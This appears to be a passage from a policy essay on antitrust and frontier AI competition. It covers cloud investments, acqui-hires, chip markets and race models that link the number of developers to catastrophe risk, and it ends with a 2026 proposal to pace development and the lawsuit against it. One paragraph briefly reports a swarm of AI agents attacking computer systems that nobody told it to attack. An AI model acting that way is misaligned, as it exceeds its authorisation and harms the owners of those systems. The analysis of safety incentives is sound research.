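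Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but its argument was plausible. Anthropic would have kept the money Google had already invested, but buyers offer less to an owner who has to sell within six months, and a low share price would have made it harder for Anthropic to raise its next round. The ban on new investment would also have cut off funding from one of its two main backers for a decade.

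How much this would have mattered depends on whether other investors would have replaced Google. By January 2025, public reports put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Amazon's at $8 billion, so Google had supplied about a quarter of their combined total. The $107 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026 suggests that it could have survived the loss of one investor. But nobody in early 2025 could have counted on that funding, and an AI company that falls behind for a year may not be able to raise that much.

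The government dropped its proposal for a forced sale on 7 March 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), evidence gathered before the hearing showed that a ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department's lawyers still worried that Google might use its money to influence AI companies, so they asked for advance notice of such deals instead. The administration had changed in January, and Mintz saw the reversal as the first concrete sign that the Trump and Biden administrations differed on how closely the department should scrutinize AI. The evidence and the change of administration could both have contributed to the decision.

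Anthropic also opposed the milder rule. Perlman (2025) reported in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* that Mehta turned down Anthropic's request to take part in the hearing. In May it filed a brief anyway, together with the industry groups Engine Advocacy and TechNet. They said the notice requirement would create a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies, and that without such investments only the largest technology companies would remain at the frontier.

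This second objection was weaker. Federal law already required companies to report large acquisitions before closing them, with a threshold of $126.4 million in 2025. The new rule would have extended a similar requirement to smaller deals and to partnerships, with a 30-day wait. A month's delay seems unlikely to deter a company from investing billions. The Department of Justice (2025) also pointed out that Google's own economist, Lorin Hitt, had testified that AI companies had plenty of capital and several cloud suppliers to choose from.

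Mehta rejected the notice rule in September 2025 because Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, and no acquisition or joint venture was part of the offence. He compared the rule to one that several states had sought in the Microsoft case, which the judge there also rejected. He did not base his decision on Anthropic's argument about investment, so the court never decided whether Google's stake in Anthropic helps or harms competition.

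### Cloud companies as investors

Google's investment was the smallest of the three AI investments that the FTC examined. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their deals. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, based on public reports.

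In return for investing in the developers, the cloud companies received shares, rights to some of the developers' revenue, and in some cases board seats, a right to be consulted, or exclusive terms. The developers got computing power at a discount but had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud service. The FTC's staff called this "circular spending" because much of the money returns to the investor. The partners could place engineers in each other's offices, and the cloud companies could see sensitive information about models, finances and customers while building competing models. The agreements also left open the possibility of the cloud companies buying the developers outright.

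In terms of the entry model, these partnerships lowered the fixed cost for OpenAI and Anthropic, which probably explains much of why two of the three leaders in 2026 are young companies. But the partnerships could raise the cost for other developers. AI chips were so scarce in 2023 that some developers reportedly waited months for servers, and a cloud company short of chips has a reason to serve the developer it partly owns first. The FTC's staff listed this as something to watch but did not claim it had happened.

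Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, went further in the FTC press release, saying that the partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of inputs. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson voted to publish the description of the deals but called the pages on possible harms speculation. He noted that the study had covered only three partnerships and had taken less than a year, and he advised readers to skip those pages or treat them with "tremendous skepticism". Yet he also thought that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC should make sure those companies didn't control the challengers. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after he signed the statement. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025),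 published that summer, the law firm Troutman still considered the study's significance uncertain.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. It ruled on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in autumn 2024. It ruled on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025, finding that the partnership did not qualify because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.

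Some of the lock-in that worried the FTC's staff has since loosened without a court order. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in January 2025, and that November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. That month Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which already used both Amazon's and Google's clouds. A developer with three cloud suppliers depends less on any one of them. But the same few large companies now have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so counting them as separate developers overstates how independent each is of the other's backers.

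### Buying a laboratory, or only its staff

Google's purchase of DeepMind affected the field more than any other acquisition, and no competition authority challenged it. DeepMind was a small London laboratory with hardly any revenue when Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. The test in merger law is whether a deal will reduce competition in a market, and Google and DeepMind did not sell competing products in 2014.

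Blocking Google's purchase of DeepMind might not have preserved an independent frontier developer. DeepMind lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year in the late 2010s, long before anyone had a chatbot to sell. Without Google, it might have found another patient owner, stayed small, or closed. The purchase also contributed to the founding of OpenAI, which nobody reviewing the deal could have predicted. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to develop advanced AI first.

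More recently, large companies have hired AI laboratories' staff and licensed their technology without buying the laboratories. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models, and paid the start-up a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. In August Google hired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. The two engineers had left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release LaMDA.

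These deals can avoid merger reporting because American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets, and a company that hires people and takes a non-exclusive licence usually buys neither. The government may therefore learn of the deal from news reports. The old company continues to exist but no longer trains frontier models. Inflection turned to selling services to businesses, and Character.AI stopped trying to build its own large models from scratch.

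The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger because Microsoft had taken over the team and its know-how, then cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Clearing it may well have been right. In the entry model, Inflection could no longer cover the fixed cost, and blocking the deal would not have lowered that cost. Blocking it might even have discouraged entry, because founders and investors take risks partly in the hope that a larger company will pay them if the business fails. The objection is that a series of such deals, each apparently too small to stop, moves the best researchers into the largest companies.

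SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 didn't change the number of frontier developers, because Musk already controlled both companies and a rocket company doesn't compete with an AI developer. The deal gave xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a richer parent to pay for its computing power. Its survival as part of a giant complicates the argument that independent developers need protection from the giants. If the fixed cost of frontier development continues to rise, more independent developers may become part of larger companies, and a strict policy against such mergers could reduce the number of developers.

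### Chips and cloud computing

The concentration scores in the table suggest that the agencies should look at chips and the cloud before models. They have started to do so, though slowly.

The most effective action in the United States was the FTC's suit in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, the British company whose designs many other chip makers use. Nvidia gave up two months later, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since built data centre processors on Arm's designs. In 2024, according to press reports, the Justice Department and the FTC divided oversight of the AI industry, with the department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC then began a wide investigation of Microsoft, covering its cloud business and software licences.

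In Europe most of the action concerns the cloud. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest digital platforms. From January 2027 a separate EU law, the Data Act, will forbid cloud companies to charge customers for switching to a competitor. In Britain, a CMA inquiry that ended in July 2025 found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British cloud market, and that technical and commercial obstacles made it hard for customers to leave. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers over dominant digital companies against both. French officials have been investigating Nvidia since 2023.

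Cheaper switching would help AI developers by weakening the contractual and technical ties that the FTC's staff described. Cheaper chips would help them more, but in the entry model the price would have to fall a long way before another company could enter. With M = 100 and four companies, a fifth can enter only when the fixed cost falls from 4 to 2.78, a drop of 31 percent. If chips make up half of the fixed cost, their price would have to fall by 61 percent. A remedy that ended an unlawful contract and cut the price of Nvidia's chips by a tenth would not change the number of developers.

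Akimitsu thinks that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers of the AI industry, because they lie abroad or in the hands of a state. TSMC in Taiwan does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one AI chip. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chip makers need in tiny amounts, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. A lawsuit can't undo an export ban, so Akimitsu looks to export controls and industrial policy instead. The argument is convincing for gallium but too sweeping for the industry as a whole, because Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American companies, and an American court could order any of them to change its contracts.

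### Whether developers can shut out companies that build on their models

Most AI companies rent a frontier model from its developer and build a product on top of it, such as a programming assistant or a customer service tool. Some developers sell competing products, so they supply their own rivals. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) uses a formal model to study when such a developer would give its rivals worse service than it gives itself. Without raising its price, the developer could answer rivals' requests more slowly, limit how much text they may send, or keep its newest features for its own product.

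A developer that does this wins some of its rivals' customers, but it loses the fees of any rivals that leave. Besanson shows that worse service pays when

α × m × s × (1 − s + r) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is the gain, where α is the portion of a product's quality that comes from the model, m is the developer's profit margin on its own product, s is that product's market share, and r is each rival's share. The right side is the loss, where p is the fee each rival pays, ρ is the chance that a rival takes part, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality rivals get.

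For example, suppose α = 0.5, m = 1.43, s = 0.3 and r = 0.1, so the gain is about 0.17. Suppose also that p = 0.3, ρ = 0.8 and q = 0.5. If a 10 percent drop in quality would drive away 5 percent of rivals (η = 0.5), the loss is 0.24, and the developer does best to treat everyone alike. If the same drop would drive away only 2.5 percent, the loss is 0.12, and the developer gains by giving its rivals worse service. The result depends largely on how easily rivals can go elsewhere.

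The main weakness of the argument is that Besanson assumes a single supplier, while a company that dislikes Anthropic's terms can turn to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese model that it runs itself. Many companies use software that switches between suppliers automatically. Besanson acknowledges this and expects the problem to be worst for products designed around one model. When he applies the theory to real companies, he bases some of the numbers on judgment rather than measurement, and he finds the conditions for shutting out rivals strongest at Google and OpenAI. He rates Anthropic as low risk for consumer chatbots but higher for programming tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on Claude.

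Besanson adds that a developer could keep its best model for chosen partners, which ordinary competition is less likely to correct. In his example from April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group. Customers outside that group couldn't get Mythos Preview by complaining about slow service. Developers may have good safety reasons for restricting a model, so it is difficult for a court to tell caution from favouritism.

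Besanson and Celani (2026), in a companion essay also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose rules for developers that many other companies depend on. A developer would have to give outside companies the same quality of service as its own products, keep records of how its AI system chooses between competing services, and offer similar customers similar terms. Auditors could test for unequal treatment by sending the same requests through the developer's own products and through the access it gives outside companies. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap of more than 15 percent in the slowest response times that lasts a week and has no documented reason. American courts would be reluctant to impose such duties because the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision limited when a company must deal with its rivals, and Besanson and Celani see a closer fit with European law.

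Enforcement that protected companies' access to rented models would not directly change the number of frontier developers, because the companies at risk mostly don't train their own models. It could increase the number of companies that might later become frontier developers. Microsoft rented search technology from other companies before it built its own engine, and an AI company could likewise earn money and learn about its customers on a rented model before training one. If developers can cut off such companies once they become a threat, those companies lose one of the cheaper ways to become frontier developers.

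### The case for holding back

ITIF, which large technology companies help to fund, argues for restraint on legal grounds. ITIF (2025) stresses that Mehta refused the notice rule, and a ban on Google favouring its own AI products, because it was not enough that such practices "could" harm competition one day. On this view, courts exist to correct proven offences, and nobody has proved one in AI. Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025) argues that broad remedies could discourage investment in AI, and that narrower ones, such as limits on exclusive contracts, would address the offence with less risk.

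There is good evidence that the market for frontier models is already competitive. A Google executive testified in 2025 that it was the most competitive market he had ever worked in, and an OpenAI executive agreed that it was very competitive. Both worked for companies that benefit when regulators leave them alone, but the 2026 rankings, in which the lead has changed every few months, support their testimony. An agency that intervenes in such a market is as likely to hinder entry as to encourage it. Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, for example, could have hindered it.

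The best reply is that plentiful funding can't be an argument against every remedy. In the same case, opponents of the government's proposals relied on the claims that investors are lining up to fund AI, as Google's economist said, and that losing Google as an investor would be a disaster for Anthropic. If funding is that plentiful, the loss would not be a disaster. If Anthropic does need Google's money that badly, the field depends on a few large companies and deserves closer attention.

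Nick Turley, the OpenAI executive who called the field competitive, also testified that "the cards are stacked against" OpenAI, because Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta could push their own assistants on their users. The Department of Justice added that some publishers' contracts guaranteed Google terms as good as any competitor's, and that this kept OpenAI from getting a better deal. OpenAI had most of the American chatbot market and still feared being shut out, so smaller companies had more reason to fear it.

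Mehta gave several reasons for letting Google favour its own products. The practice was unlike the exclusive contracts he had found unlawful, the government had too little proof that it shut rivals out, and other AI companies commonly did the same. Meta offered its assistant through Instagram and WhatsApp, xAI put Grok into X, and Microsoft built Copilot into its browser, so a ban on Google alone would have handicapped one competitor among many. The decision is fair to Google, but it does not help Anthropic, which has no phone, browser or social network through which to reach the public, or new companies trying to become frontier developers.

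## Whether more developers means less safety

Competition law counts an extra competitor as a gain, but frontier developers have worried publicly about having too many. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites OpenAI's charter, in which the company warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promises there to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building highly capable AI first. A company with four close rivals may lose its customers if it spends another six months testing a model, a delay it could manage if nobody were close behind. Several mathematical models support this worry, though their results differ on how much the number of companies matters.

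### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

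A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher. The gain and the loss balance when

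s = μ / (e × n).

At safety level s, the probability of disaster is 1 − s. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent probability of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 percent. The same reduction in safety improves a team's chance of winning equally in both races. But a team in the five-team race has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

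The other versions of the model assume that teams know their own capability, or everyone's. These are the probabilities of disaster from the published formulas, with e equal to 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
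| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams.

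For example, if e is 1 and the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Adding a third team at 0.2 changes nothing, but adding one at 0.8 cuts the leader's safety level to 0.1. By this logic, an antitrust remedy would have little effect on safety if it kept a distant follower in business, but a large effect if it brought a follower level with the leader. In the model, splitting the leader into two equal companies would eliminate all precautions, an extreme result that shows how crude the model is.

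Extra teams can also make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

### A breakup and a new entrant

A breakup and a new entrant both add a company, but a breakup divides existing resources while an entrant brings its own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide a fixed pool of resources. It finds that with more companies, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety.

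They also question a more reassuring idea from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which suggested that competing companies might cut precautions until winning was barely worthwhile. In the 2026 model, once the market passes a critical size, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving their goal to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work.

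Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race that companies enter with their own computing power. The race runs from when AI automates the engineering of AI models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a disaster at any company ruins them all, and finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
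|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, each for itself | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, each for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies, each for itself | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for three companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each company considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and that share shrinks as the field grows. Each new rival is also one more company to take the prize from. The 75 percent figure for three companies is an assumption that comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of a head start to fit that figure, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the percentages.

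A smaller reward for arriving first would lower the risk of catastrophe about as much as having fewer companies. If a head start mattered half as much, the probability of catastrophe with three companies would fall to 49 percent, slightly below the figure for two. Antitrust remedies that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers might reduce that reward, since a company that arrives second could still win customers.

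### Models that give a different answer

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two countries, so the weaker side sometimes wins. Luck reduces the reward for cutting corners. It can also make public knowledge of each side's position safer than secrecy, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when small leads nearly always decide the race. Danger is also greater when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. AI seems closer to that case, since several companies release frontier models at the same time.

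*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that must decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. If their technologies are similar, the first release shows the other company whether its own system is safe. When tests are reliable, the advantage of being first can push both companies to release too early. When tests are poor, each may wait for the other to take the risk, so both release later than would be best for their joint profits.

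*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that build products on a model they rent from a developer. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and reputation, so an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore leads these companies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits. The developer may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. This is a good argument for competition among companies that use AI models. It applies less to competition among frontier developers, because the paper's main economic model has only one developer and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers can punish a supplier for frequent errors, but they may not notice a rare danger in time.

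Many models, including the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), have only two players, so they can't show the effect of a third or fifth developer. Experiments are even rarer. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each player repeatedly chooses between a safe step, which costs money and adds 1 point of progress, and an unsafe step, which adds 1.5 points and raises the risk of a private setback. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the player who is ahead at the end wins a prize.

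*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing the two-player version took more unsafe steps when they were behind and reacted to their opponent's last move. If companies behave the same way, a larger field would be more dangerous partly because more companies would be behind. But the players risked only a setback to themselves, not a disaster for everyone.

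Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the question. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a study that found that concentrated industries spent more on pollution control, and later work that contradicted it.

### Why many companies find it harder to keep an agreement

Companies in a dangerous race could agree to slow down. The standard model of repeated competition, which economists use to study price fixing, shows why the number of companies matters to such an agreement.

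Suppose N identical companies agree on a high price and share a profit of $100 million a year equally. A company that secretly undercuts the others takes the whole $100 million for one year. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be what a dollar next year is worth to the company today. Staying in the agreement is worth 100/N million dollars a year forever, or 100/(N × (1 − δ)) million today, while cheating is worth 100 million. The company stays only if

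δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

The threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. In a larger group, each member has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by cheating.

Future profits are worth less to a company that thinks the race will end soon. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that somebody wins for good, δ can't be higher than 0.7, which is enough to sustain an agreement among three companies but not four. Slow detection also makes agreements harder to sustain. If a cheater gets two years before the others notice, the δ that four companies need rises from 0.75 to about 0.87.

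One company could also slow down alone and hope that others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think others would follow if the commitment were credible. Gan is less optimistic and finds that when one of three companies slows to the pace that would suit all three, the other two reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

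Rivals may respond to a small slowdown by slowing down or speeding up, depending on the size of the prize and the number of companies. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what each company keeps whether it wins or not, where N is the number of companies. With two companies, any prize is large enough, but with three it must be more than three times as large as what each company keeps, and with four more than eight times.

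### How a pact on speed differs from a pact on prices

A price agreement moves money from customers to companies. An agreement to limit research speed also makes customers worse off, because better AI models arrive later, but it protects outsiders who would suffer in a disaster. Gan thinks this supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, though Gan's model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

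Cheating on a speed agreement is harder to detect than cheating on a price agreement, and it may benefit the cheater for longer. A company has to show customers its prices, but it can keep a new model to itself for months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the longer a company's progress stays hidden, the harder it is for two companies to keep to a slower pace. A price cut stops being profitable once rivals match it, but a lead in AI can grow. Choi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best models uses them to build the next ones faster.

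On the other hand, a company that breaks a speed agreement also endangers itself, which gives it a reason to keep its word that price-fixing companies lack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster grows as the leading company moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, both companies race. At moderate risk they may either race or hold back, and when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leader then gets only so far ahead and pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

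The usual punishment for cheating is also less useful for agreements to slow AI development. A price war hurts the companies but helps customers. Rivals might hesitate to punish a company that broke an agreement to slow down, because doing so would mean resuming a race that puts everyone at risk.

An agreement among American companies would also leave out the Chinese developers a few months behind them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within one country, but that this is hard across borders.

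### The case for more developers

If banks, hospitals and power companies relied on one AI model, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once. Choi and colleagues list this among the main risks of general-purpose AI. Having more developers reduces this risk only if their models fail in different ways, and models built with similar methods may have the same faults.

Even if models fail independently, the benefit of having more developers depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent, so customers almost always have a backup. But the chance that at least one fails is about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single model. More developers make outages less serious, but they make a catastrophe more likely if one bad model is enough to cause it.

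Several developers can also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. That July, safety researchers at both companies publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Few outsiders have the staff and equipment to examine a frontier model as closely as a rival can, and a company alone at the frontier would have no rival to do it.

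Concentrated power is a separate concern from accidents. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that control of AI by a few companies conflicts with democratic principles. They propose sending each request to whichever of many specialized models suits it best, with independent "judge" models rating the choices. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which sells such routing, so they have a commercial interest. The paper also argues that frontier developers have reason to understate their models' risks, partly because competition is intense. But that is a reason to want fewer close rivals or smaller rewards for winning.

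An article in Lawfare argues that AI development is not a race, because it has no finish line, knowledge leaks quickly to competitors, and AI products have few of the network effects that would keep an early leader ahead. The frequent changes of leader in 2026 support this. If being first is worth little, an extra developer adds little danger. But companies act on how much they believe being first is worth, and the same article warns that talk of a race itself rewards speed over caution.

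### Testing and safety promises in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which may be partly true. That month it also revised its safety rules to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the rules, OpenAI would first check that any such change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce it.

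Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if less careful ones continued. Anthropic's decision is the clearest evidence of competitive pressure, because the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason.

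Some commitments have grown stronger. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about safety risks. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan calculates that if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the companies would use some of the extra safety to develop AI faster.

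These cases show that frontier developers watch each other when they set their safety rules. They don't show that five developers are more dangerous than three, because several close rivals were already competing throughout 2025 and 2026. The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is Google's chatbot, which the company held back until a single newcomer's success with ChatGPT led it to end the delay.

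## The 2026 proposal to slow down together, and the lawsuit against it

Companies that push each other to hurry could agree to slow down, although such an agreement gets harder to keep as more of them join. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed something like this, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind welcomed it the same day. Six days later, four customers sued all four companies. The lawsuit accuses the rivals of cooperating too closely, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, whereas the famous technology cases were mostly about what one dominant company did to its rivals.

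### From a staff statement to a training delay

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and could prove it. On 28 July about 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They wanted the methods ready in case a slowdown became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

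Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

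Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei saw that the second step had a legal problem. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but did not need to join the companies' talks, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

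Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). On 21 September, OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States.

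Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. He still opposed stopping or pausing development altogether. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also postponed some of its own training. Parekh reported that the company delayed starting its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

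The second essay relies more than the first on legislation and on steps that Anthropic can take alone, which carry less legal risk than an agreement between companies. But nobody has shown that the lawsuit caused this change, and the first essay had already called on governments to impose the evaluators on everyone.

### What the subscribers allege

The four plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They filed in federal court in Northern California on 18 September and want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They say that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money than they should. They want a court order against the slowdown and three times their losses, the amount antitrust law awards to private plaintiffs who win.

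The plaintiffs' only factual sources are executives' public statements and press reports, and they have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance. They argue that Amodei would not have requested a waiver if he thought the conduct was plainly legal, and that Altman's refusal to wait proves intent.

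The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between the most powerful companies in the industry. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, and they don't claim that the companies invented the dangers.

The case seems to be at its earliest stage. No ruling had been reported by early December, and the court has not yet decided whether the four plaintiffs can represent the other subscribers. Defendants in such cases normally first ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. That request would test whether the public statements could amount to an agreement.

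### Whether public statements can make an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only joint conduct. One company may slow down for any reason, and several may slow down at the same time if each decides for itself. They violate Section 1 only if they make a shared commitment, which can be informal. The agreement itself is the offence, so the plaintiffs could in principle win a ruling against a pact that the companies never carried out.

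The best precedent for the subscribers is *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court decision. A chain of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on its competitors. The distributors largely complied. Nobody produced evidence that they had talked to one another, but the Court said it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part. The essay looks much like that letter, since it invited named rivals to coordinate and they answered in public.

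But the distributors changed their contracts, while the AI companies mostly expressed support for an idea. Amodei had proposed no particular speed, date or model, so it is hard to say what the others accepted. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new leading models in October and November, which companies that had agreed to hold back would not do.

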